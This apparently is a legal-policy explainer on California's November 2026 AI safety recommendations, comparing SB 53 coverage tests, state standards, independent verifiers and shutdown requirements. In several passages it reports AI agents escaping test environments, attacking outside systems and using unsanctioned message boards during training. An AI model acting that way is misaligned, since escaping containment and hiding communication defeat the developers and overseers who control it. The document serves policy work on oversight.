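# California's November 2026 AI safety recommendations: which developers they would cover and what compliance would require

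## The recommendations and the law they would change

On 18 November 2026, California released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report recommending tighter rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which handles the state government's internal administration and technology, wrote the report. GovOps consulted four outside experts and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to the accompanying release from Governor Gavin Newsom's office, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

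The report advises the legislature and binds no company. GovOps cannot amend a statute, so its proposals would take effect only if legislators passed a bill containing them and a governor signed it. Newsom released the recommendations in Washington, D.C., and also called on Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or at least treat it as a minimum standard, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

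GovOps wants to strengthen the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Most of the law's duties depend on two terms defined in its text, which AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, trained on a broad range of data and adaptable to many tasks, whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. If its annual revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeds $500 million, it is a large frontier developer and must meet additional requirements.

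Catastrophic risk has a longer definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
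- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet both parts of the test to be "catastrophic" under SB 53. An AI system that breaks into one company's servers on its own and copies some files has carried out a cyberattack, but the risk of such an attack does not qualify unless the foreseeable harm exceeds 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

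A third term, recursive self-improvement (RSI), comes from the November proposals. The Governor of California's release describes it as a scenario in which an AI model can design its own successor without human input. SB 53 does not define or limit RSI. Its closest provision requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

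### What SB 53 requires now

SB 53 has five main duties:

- A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a large one must include summaries of its risk assessments.
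- A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
- Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
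- A developer must not retaliate against "covered employees" who report serious dangers, and must tell them their rights and give them an anonymous way to report, as the law firm Boies Schiller explained in Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*.

Some of these duties require less than they appear to. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold can complete its transparency report without discussing danger, by giving only its web address, a contact channel, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the group of people whom the law protects as whistleblowers.

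Most of what SB 53 requires depends on the framework, which the company writes itself. The law lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the company would consider a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased models against theft. The company must describe its approach to each topic. The statute sets no such thresholds itself, prescribes no test that a model must pass, and gives no official the power to reject a framework as inadequate.

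Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous only once it can guide a complete novice through every step of making a pathogen. If the developer publishes that threshold and keeps to it, it has complied with this part of SB 53, even if most biologists would have set a much lower threshold.

A large frontier developer violates the law if it departs from its published framework. Any frontier developer violates the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The law firm Skadden, in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), put the maximum penalty at $1 million and noted that the act creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

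The company can also change its own framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so outsiders checking its account may see only part of the evidence.

There was a reasonable case for starting with SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may lock in ineffective policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. According to the report, SB 53 eases the dilemma by trusting the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims, and legislators can use the evidence to write better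 rules later. On this view, a stricter second law would be the next step in the same plan.

SB 53's weak point is verification. The law requires a large frontier developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and to disclose how far they were involved with each new model, but does not require it to give any assessor access. The November recommendations are largely meant to close that gap.

### From the 2024 veto to the 2026 order

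California came close to enacting a stricter law before SB 53. In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to adopt safety protocols before they began training a model. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill would also have required risk assessments and safeguards subject to third-party auditing, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Before training started, a developer would also have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown," according to the bill digest on LegiPlex, a legislative tracking site.

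Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his letter, quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*, he also wanted any solution to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. Neither objection was specific to the shutdown requirement, which left him some room to return to it.

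After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts to supply the missing analysis. In their March 2025 draft, they asked lawmakers to consider four measures, as listed in KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025): mandatory disclosure of risks, independent third-party evaluation of models, protection for whistleblowers, and a possible system for reporting harmful models to the government. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), followed in June, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

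SB 53 addressed disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting but mostly left out outside evaluation. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it lacks SB 1047's annual third-party audits, pre-training safety procedures, 72-hour deadline for incident reports, full shutdown capability and larger penalties tied to computing cost. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to a later California Assembly analysis. California had therefore dropped mandatory outside checks twice in two years, by vetoing SB 1047 and amending SB 53, before the events of 2026 revived the idea.

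In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Newsom also cited individuals' apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and agents' hacking, which sometimes went unnoticed for months.

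SB 53 was meant to generate evidence about AI risk, but it did not clearly require companies to report these incidents. California officials said that the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no breakout had clearly met the threshold by the end of November.

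Newsom responded on 18 September 2026 with an order to his own agencies, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. It gave GovOps until 16 November to advise him, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts, on whether changes to state AI safety law were technically feasible and likely to work. He named four changes that the advice had to cover:

- requiring large frontier developers to host independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies certified by the state under a law he had just signed, SB 813, inside their labs for periodic audits and evaluations;
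- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking on an ongoing basis that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, such as the recent ones.

The order also set two deadlines for carrying out existing law. GovOps must publish the criteria and procedures for organizations applying to become IVOs by 1 May 2027. It must complete its first tasks under AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, by 1 December 2027.

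Newsom announced the outside advisers on 23 September. Jason Goldman was the first White House Chief Digital Officer and an early product leader at Google and Twitter. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI. Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Rob Reich, a professor at Stanford University, formerly advised the federal AI Safety Institute. GovOps wrote the report with their advice and is responsible for its contents.

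The advisers had less than eight weeks between their announcement and the deadline, whereas the group that Newsom convened after the 2024 veto took until the following June to publish its final report. Two months is enough time to choose a direction, but not much for settling technical questions such as how to verify that a kill switch works on a model running in many data centers at once.

### What GovOps proposed

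GovOps recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. Developers would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They would have to report a wider range of safety incidents and disclose more about their use of AI to do AI research. They would also need an independently verified plan for shutting down their models, called a risk containment protocol. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (RSI).

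Some of the recommendations go beyond what Newsom asked for. His four items included neither a cap on RSI nor baseline standards set by the state, though he asked for "at least" those four. His order envisioned verification against standards that an IVO judged adequate, whereas GovOps would have the state set the baseline itself. The shutdown proposal is also stronger than the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. That bill would have required developers to build the capability to shut a model down, and GovOps would also let state officials order them to use it.

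Companies that want to prepare will probably turn first to law firms' analyses of the report. A good analysis can compare each recommendation with SB 53, work out which developers it would probably reach, and identify the new duties. It can also show where the recommendations are unclear. For example, the Governor's office refers to baseline standards for "all AI developers" but independent oversight for "powerful AI models", so a company that builds only small models may not know whether the baseline standards would apply to it.

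The GovOps report contains only recommendations, so lawyers cannot yet say how a bill would answer that question or what thresholds, deadlines, penalties and exemptions it would contain. When Skadden wrote about SB 53 in October 2025, it could state what liability the act did and did not create because the act was already law. Proposals can also change before they are enacted. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits in 2030, but the final law does not.

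## Which developers would be covered

SB 53 classifies developers using one threshold for computing and one for revenue. GovOps would reportedly keep both and also cover companies that spend heavily on frontier research or have a model of any size that could cause catastrophic harm. Neither addition has a figure or test yet, so whether some companies would be covered depends on choices legislators have yet to make.

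### The two tests in SB 53

The first test is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are individual calculations such as additions and multiplications. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 8,000 years to perform that many, while 100,000 such chips would take about a month.

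The count includes the computing used in the first training run and in later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller, more specific set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) and any other material change that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. A model can therefore cross the threshold after its first training run. Engineers commonly estimate the computing for a training run as six times the number of model parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A developer that trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would use about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. If it then spends 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model.

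The test applies to each model separately. A company that trains ten unrelated models at 5 × 10^25 operations each has no frontier model, even though its total is five times the threshold. The definition does not mention computing used for failed experiments or for running a finished model. It also covers only foundation models, the act's term for general-purpose models. A system that only designs proteins would probably fall outside the law even if it passed 10^26 operations.

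A company becomes a frontier developer on the day it starts training a model, provided it intends to use that much computing, even if it never finishes or releases the model. Because the definition includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, a company apparently remains a frontier developer after it stops frontier work.

Under the second test, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, so a company could not avoid the threshold by moving its models into a subsidiary with no sales. The revenue can come from any business. A supermarket chain with more than $500 million in grocery sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model.

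The test uses the previous year's revenue, so it lags behind fast growth. A frontier developer that earned $50 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 would not count as large until 1 January 2027.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, and may not make misleading statements or retaliate against whistleblowers. Large frontier developers must also keep a frontier AI framework and review it at least once a year, summarize their risk assessments for the public and Cal OES, and run an internal channel through which employees can raise dangers anonymously.

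A developer with no frontier model has none of these duties. A frontier developer does not have to report incidents involving its smaller models, though the act encourages it to.

### What GovOps would change

GovOps reportedly recommends keeping the $500 million revenue test, but a company would also qualify if it spent more than a set amount on frontier research. GovOps would also treat any model that could cause catastrophic harm as a frontier model, even if training took fewer than 10^26 operations.

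The most natural way to combine these changes is as two conditions, one about the model and one about the company:

| | The model | | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer now | more than 10^26 operations | and | more than $500 million in revenue |
| Large frontier developer as proposed | more than 10^26 operations, or able to cause catastrophic harm | and | more than $500 million in revenue, or research spending above an amount to be set |

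For the spending test, a bill would have to set a dollar figure and define frontier research, which is hard when the same engineers work on both next year's model and current products. It would also have to say whether an affiliate's spending counts, as its revenue does now, and how to value computing that a lab receives from an investor in return for shares. Finally, it would have to specify whether the test uses last year's spending, as with revenue, or the current budget.

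The capability test has a drafting problem as well as a scientific one. SB 53 already defines catastrophic risk, and its thresholds for casualties and damage are the obvious ones to borrow. But the act defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so if a bill defined a frontier model as one that poses catastrophic risk, the two definitions would be circular. Drafters could avoid this by redefining catastrophic risk as a risk from any foundation model, or from any AI model if they wanted to include specialized systems such as the protein designer. They would also have to amend the definition of a frontier developer, which currently requires the person to have used, or to intend to use, the specified amount of computing.

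Legislators could write the missing figures into a bill or leave them to an agency. They considered both options for SB 53. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a July analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). The enacted law fixes the numbers in the statute. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise on whether the act's definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer need changing, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Another firm, BCLP, explained that the department must assess whether the definitions still reflect the technology and align with national and international standards.

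The department's first recommendations are therefore due about six weeks after the GovOps report's release. They could supply some of the missing numbers but, like the GovOps report, would not bind the legislature.

This is consistent with the plan behind SB 53. In the act's findings, legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that models from such companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and more legislation might be needed then. A commentary in the National Law Review advised businesses that the definitions "will likely expand over time".

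### "All AI developers", or only the large ones

The Governor's office described the recommendations more broadly than GovOps did. Its release lists "Baseline standards for all AI developers" among the new proposals and adds that "all AI companies" would have to follow them. GovOps reportedly addresses its proposal to "all large frontier AI developers". A two-person startup that makes a scheduling assistant for dentists would have to meet state safety standards under the Governor's wording, but not under GovOps's.

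The GovOps report's narrower wording is the better guide because the report contains the actual recommendations, while the press release summarizes them. That wording also fits Newsom's September instruction to GovOps to study outside audits for large frontier developers.

The broad version would also be hard to carry out. If every AI company needed independent testing, the state would need enough certified verifiers for thousands of businesses, and GovOps does not have to publish its criteria for applicants until May 2027.

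A company that builds only small, ordinary models can reasonably expect that the baseline standards will not apply to it. The wording of definitions in any bill is still worth checking, because the GovOps report does not prevent legislators from adopting the Governor's wording.

### Five cases

The table shows the results of both sets of tests for five kinds of developer. The last column covers the case where legislators adopt the recommendations with the two conditions above.

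| Developer | Under SB 53 now | Under the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A leading lab with models above 10^26 operations and billions in revenue | Certain: large frontier developer | Certain: large frontier developer |
| A heavily funded lab with little revenue that is training a model above 10^26 operations | Certain: frontier developer, but not a large one | Likely: large frontier developer |
| A small developer with a cheap but dangerous model | Certain: no duties | Likely: frontier developer. Undecided: whether the main new duties would apply |
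| A company that fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model | Likely: no duties | Likely: no duties for ordinary fine-tuning. Undecided: fine-tuning that makes a model dangerous |
| A foreign developer that meets both SB 53 tests and sells access to its model in California | Likely: large frontier developer | Likely: large frontier developer |

The leading lab meets both of the existing tests, and GovOps would keep both, so nothing about its status depends on the missing figures.

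The spending test is meant to cover a **heavily funded lab**, such as one that has raised $5 billion from investors, sells nothing, and is training a model well above 10^26 operations for its own researchers to use. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so this lab does not have to publish one. It also does not have to write a framework or send Cal OES summaries of internal risk, because those duties apply only to large frontier developers. It must report critical safety incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblower protections, but SB 53 requires little else of it. If an investor controlled the lab, the investor's revenue would count toward the lab's total and could immediately make it a large frontier developer. A minority stake without control would not have that effect.

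A spending test would probably cover this lab, since any threshold meant to cover well-funded labs would have to be well below $5 billion. A lab that has raised the same money but has not yet started a large training run would meet the condition about the company but not the one about the model, so its coverage would depend on whether legislators decided that spending alone was enough.

Small developers are the hardest case for the proposals. A ten-person company might use 10^24 operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold, to train a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. SB 53 does not cover this company. Under the capability test, its model would become a frontier model and the company a frontier developer. But it would not have $500 million in revenue or, presumably, enough research spending to count as a large developer. If the baseline standards and outside verification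 apply only to large frontier developers, the company would have only the lighter duties that SB 53 gives every frontier developer.

That would be a strange outcome for a test meant to identify dangerous models. Legislators could avoid it by applying the full set of duties to any developer whose model has catastrophic capabilities, regardless of size. The ten-person company would then face obligations designed for the richest labs and might have to withdraw its model. Many people would consider that the right result if the model can do what the example supposes.

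When a company fine-tunes another developer's model, whether the company is covered may depend on whose computing counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical parameters, so anyone can download and modify them. Suppose the original developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model, and an insurer then uses 10^22 more to teach it about the insurer's policies. The total is well over the threshold, but the insurer's own computing is only a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

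SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests counting only the insurer's own small share. But another clause includes "the original training run" in the total, which makes this less clear. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), summarizing the act, also counts the initial run and any later fine-tuning together and does not discuss what happens when different companies carry them out. On the widest reading, the insurer would be a frontier developer, and a large one if it had enough premium income. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would cover a great many ordinary businesses and contradict the legislature's stated wish to spare companies behind the frontier.

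A company can use modest fine-tuning to remove an open-weight model's safeguards or teach it dangerous skills. Under the capability test, the resulting model would count as a frontier model if it could cause catastrophic harm, however little computing the company had used. Legislators would then have to decide whether the company that made the change, the original developer or both should be responsible for it. A business that only pays to use someone else's model, and trains nothing, would not become a developer under any of these tests.

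SB 53's definitions do not exempt **foreign developers**. The law applies to "a person" who trains a frontier model and does not say where the training must happen. Morrison Foerster addressed its advice to companies that do business in California and develop foundation models, and a foreign lab that sells subscriptions to Californians does both. It is less certain that the law would reach a lab that only posts its weights online for download, because a California court would need a sufficient connection between the lab and the state. Even if the state won a judgment, it could struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or property in the United States. Such a lab would also have to consider the frontier AI laws enacted by New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with SB 53.

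A proposed California ballot measure treated location differently. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's fiscal adviser, it would have created a state AI safety commission with authority over "frontier AI companies", defined partly as those doing substantial AI research and development in California. Such a definition makes enforcement easier, but it would also exempt a foreign lab from rules that bind its Californian competitors and give those competitors a reason to move their research out of the state.

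### Choosing between the tests

The choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, as Ziosi and colleagues argued in their Carnegie report on SB 53. There is a good argument for each of the four tests for coverage, but each test fails in a different way.

Computing is the easiest measure to apply in advance, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it begins and can tell whether the law applies. An auditor can check the figure against records of chips and running time. More computing has also tended to produce more capable models, so it is a reasonable first estimate of danger.

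Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it relied on the amount of computing used to train a model, and the experts he then convened shared his objection, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, called computing an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny", according to the news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*. The experts objected to relying on computing alone because training needs keep changing and the number of operations doesn't measure how people use a model.

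A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would push more ordinary products above 10^26. The law would then cover more harmless models while missing some dangerous ones. In their March 2025 draft, which BCLP quotes, the experts asked for thresholds that officials could readily update. Yearly advice from the Department of Technology is a rather weak version of that.

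The case for a revenue test is mostly about fairness, since a company with $500 million in sales can afford lawyers and outside evaluators and a startup often cannot. Revenue is also easy to check. But it has almost no connection with how dangerous a model is. Having no customers does not make a developer's model safer, and a lab that keeps its best model for internal use may have little revenue because it is not selling that model.

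Research spending is a better measure of what a lab is trying to build, and a lab that can spend billions on research can afford an audit. But private companies do not usually publish these figures, and two labs doing identical work could report different totals if one rents its chips and the other bought them years ago. A company near the threshold would also have a strong incentive to book its research as product development. Legislators could limit this by counting all spending on AI computing and technical staff, but that would include some companies that do no frontier research.

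A capability test is the only one aimed directly at the harm, and it comes closest to what Newsom asked for in 2024. It also has the most serious practical flaw. Someone has to evaluate a model to find out whether the law applies to it, but the law would not require anything of the developer until it applied. A developer that did not want to know could skip the evaluation. Even a willing developer could get the wrong answer, since evaluators who spend more time with a model, or give it better tools, often find abilities that others missed. And a developer planning a training run could not be sure whether the law would apply until the model existed.

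Combining computing and capability would solve part of this. Legislators could require every developer that reaches a lower computing threshold, perhaps 10^25 operations, to run a short set of standard tests, and then apply the heavier duties only to models that showed dangerous abilities. Computing would then serve as an easy first screen, as the 2025 expert group suggested. This would still miss the ten-person company with its 10^24-operation model, and a threshold low enough to cover that company would also cover thousands of harmless developers. For models that small, the state would probably have to rely on incident reports, whistleblowers and outside researchers to find the dangerous ones.

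Legislators may not follow GovOps's tests at all, judging by the first bills of the new session. State senator Josh Becker announced one on 4 December in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* and introduced it three days later with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. The bill would limit the share of computing that companies devote to recursive self-improvement. Becker said it would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

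Unlike the 10^26 threshold, a ranking like that never goes out of date. But the bill would need a way to measure speed, and a lab could enter or leave the top five because of what its rivals did. The sixth-place lab would have no duties under the bill even if its models were just as dangerous as those of the fifth-place lab. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a separate package, introduced the same day, would create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans. That package is closer in subject to the GovOps report, so its definitions will be an early sign of whether the legislature supports the spending and capability tests.

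## State safety standards and independent verification

SB 53 leaves each large developer to set its own safety thresholds. GovOps recommends that the state set a minimum and that outside organizations check whether developers meet it. According to the Governor of California's press release, these checks would start during training.

Two existing laws, SB 813 on independent verification organizations (IVOs) and AB 1405 on AI auditors, provide part of the legal framework. Neither requires developers to hire a verifier.

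### What the state would set

The release says that the state would write the baseline standards but lists no test, threshold or safeguard that they would contain. Two reactions collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) give a little more detail. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, welcomed "government-defined minimum safety and security standards", so the standards would apparently cover security, such as protecting a model against theft, as well as how the model behaves. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, wrote that GovOps wants the state to have the authority to set mandatory minimum standards. That suggests legislators would let an agency draft the standards rather than write technical rules into a statute.

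A standard could set a threshold at which safeguards are required. For the developer with a lax pathogen threshold in the earlier example, the state could set a stricter one, such as the model being able to give serious help to someone with a biology degree. A standard could also prescribe a procedure, such as a fixed set of tests before every release, and leave the developer to judge the results. Or it could prescribe a particular safeguard, such as storing the model so that no single employee can copy it. A threshold would hold every company to the same standard only if they all measured the ability in the same way. A procedure is easier to check, but a company can follow one without learning much about its model.

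SB 813 already puts GovOps in charge of IVOs, so it is the obvious body to write the standards, but legislators have considered another. An earlier version of the bill would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission by July 2027 to develop standards for auditors to use. A California Assembly analysis describes a version in which the state would have set both minimum and "advanced" safety standards. Legislators removed the commission and the standards before passing the bill at the end of August. GovOps is therefore asking them to accept state standards less than three months after they took them out of a bill, although the summer's break-ins have since become a much bigger political issue.

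Whoever writes the standards will have to keep them current. SB 813 offers a usable model. It requires GovOps to regularly review its criteria for verifiers and revise them as technology, law and industry practice change. A bill could apply the same duty to the safety standards. If legislators put the standards in the statute itself, as they did with SB 53's computing threshold, every update would need a new bill.

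The main argument against state standards, which also underlies SB 53, is that the companies know more than the state does. A minimum standard partly answers this, since a company could still do more. But a low minimum could weaken safety if it replaced companies' own frameworks, because a developer that had promised stricter safeguards could then drop them. Legislators could prevent that by keeping SB 53's framework requirement alongside the new standards.

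### The two laws signed in September

SB 813 defines an IVO as an AI auditor that GovOps has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods for assessing them. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires GovOps to write the application requirements, the designation criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. GovOps must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature.

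AB 1405 applies more broadly. It regulates any "covered AI audit", which means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. Once the law takes full effect, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering. To register, an auditor must list the California laws it audits under, describe its services and submit its operating procedure, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state judges an auditor's quality only when designating it as an IVO, not when registering it.

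Participation is voluntary under both laws. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI model in California. GovOps would reverse this for large frontier developers, so legislators would have to amend that clause or override it in a new law.

The voluntary version passed the Assembly 67–6 and the Senate with no votes against the final text, though seven senators had opposed an earlier version in January (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). A mandate would probably attract more opposition, so these margins are a poor guide to whether one would pass.

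In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let developers volunteer to have their AI models certified by private bodies. A developer with a certified model would have had a complete defense against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Legislators weakened the defense to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant to such a lawsuit but does not settle it. Developers might still want an audit to reassure customers or insurers, but most of the legal benefit is gone. A mandate would give them a different reason to take part.

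Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, according to a California Senate analysis of the 2025 version. The bill may still be good policy, but GovOps will have to be careful if the bill's early supporters are among the first applicants. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed the 2025 version.

Newsom's September order moved up two of the laws' deadlines:

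| Step | Date in the statute | Date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| GovOps publishes the criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| GovOps sets up the auditor registry, its fees and a way to report misconduct | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered auditors may no longer carry out covered audits | 1 January 2029 | unchanged |

A governor can tell an agency to finish early but cannot move up the start date the legislature has set for a ban. For the thirteen months after December 2027, auditors could apparently register, but AB 1405 would not stop unregistered auditors from working.

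The May 2027 deadline is only for making the application requirements available. Neither SB 813 nor the order sets a deadline for designating the first IVO. If the legislature passed a mandate early in 2027 that took effect immediately, developers would have to hire certified verifiers before any existed. A workable bill would need a later start date or a temporary way to approve verifiers.

### Certifying, choosing and paying a verifier

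An applicant would have to show GovOps its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods it planned to use. GovOps must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. Independence includes having no operational or management dependence on the developer or its affiliates.

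GovOps must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. These must account for failings such as misleading statements in the IVO's application or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

GovOps left the legislature to decide who selects and who pays a developer's certified verifier, according to Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research organization LawAI. Bullock called that "an encouraging sign", which is fair if the alternative was to settle both questions in eight weeks. But it leaves a large gap in the proposal, because the whole scheme's success could depend on the answers.

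The cheapest arrangement for the state would be to let developers choose and pay their own verifiers, as companies do with financial auditors. SB 813 already allows an IVO to accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This condition rules out a bonus for a clean report, but a verifier known for harsh findings still may not get the next contract.

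Under a second arrangement, the developer would pay a fee but the state would assign the verifier. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants and recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the European Union has gone further toward public control of expertise by appointing 60 independent experts in June 2026. Having the state assign verifiers would do more for their independence than any rule about the size of the fee, but officials would need enough technical knowledge to match verifiers to labs.

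AB 1405 adds rules for individual auditors. They may not audit work that their own firm designed or carried out for the client. Someone who held a relevant job at the developer may not join an audit of that work for 12 months after leaving. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the developer while working on the audit.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law has no such waiting period, so an evaluator could start work at a lab immediately after auditing it. With verifiers working inside labs for long stretches, legislators have a good reason to restore the 12-month ban.

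### What a verifier could see and test

Under current law, an auditor sees only what the developer agrees to show, because AB 1405 gives the auditor no right to enter a lab or demand records. It does require the audit report to list any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available.

GovOps reportedly wants verifiers to have full access. Newsom's order had asked about placing them onsite, and Woodside listed "mandatory embedded evaluators" among the report's recommendations. A bill would need to spell out what full access covers. Evaluators would probably need these things:

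- models that the company uses internally and has not released;
- versions without the usual safeguards, since a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it;
- the original logs of what models did during training and testing;
- interviews with the staff who ran the training.

The developer could run the model on its own computers while the verifier chose the tests and watched the results, so the verifier would not need to take a copy away.

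Verifiers would examine both documents and models. Newsom had asked about checking the safety documents that SB 53 requires, and the recommendations would also require independent auditors to test the models, according to Johnson (2026) in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Both checks are necessary because a company can fail to follow a well-written framework or carelessly store a model that passed its tests. Verifiers would also review developers' containment plans and their reports on automated AI research.

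The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is good evidence for starting the checks during training. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that the main model involved was an unreleased internal OpenAI model. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. A verifier who tested each model just before its release would have arrived too late, but one already working in the lab in May might have noticed the boards.

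Verification during training has to be selective, because labs train many experimental models and discard most of them. A bill could set checkpoints, for example before a large training run, when a model is first able to act on outside systems, before staff start using it, and before public release. An embedded evaluator could watch for unexpected changes between checkpoints. Each added checkpoint may make a lab wait for someone else's approval, so the bill should specify whether the verifier can delay the work or only report on it.

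### From findings to consequences

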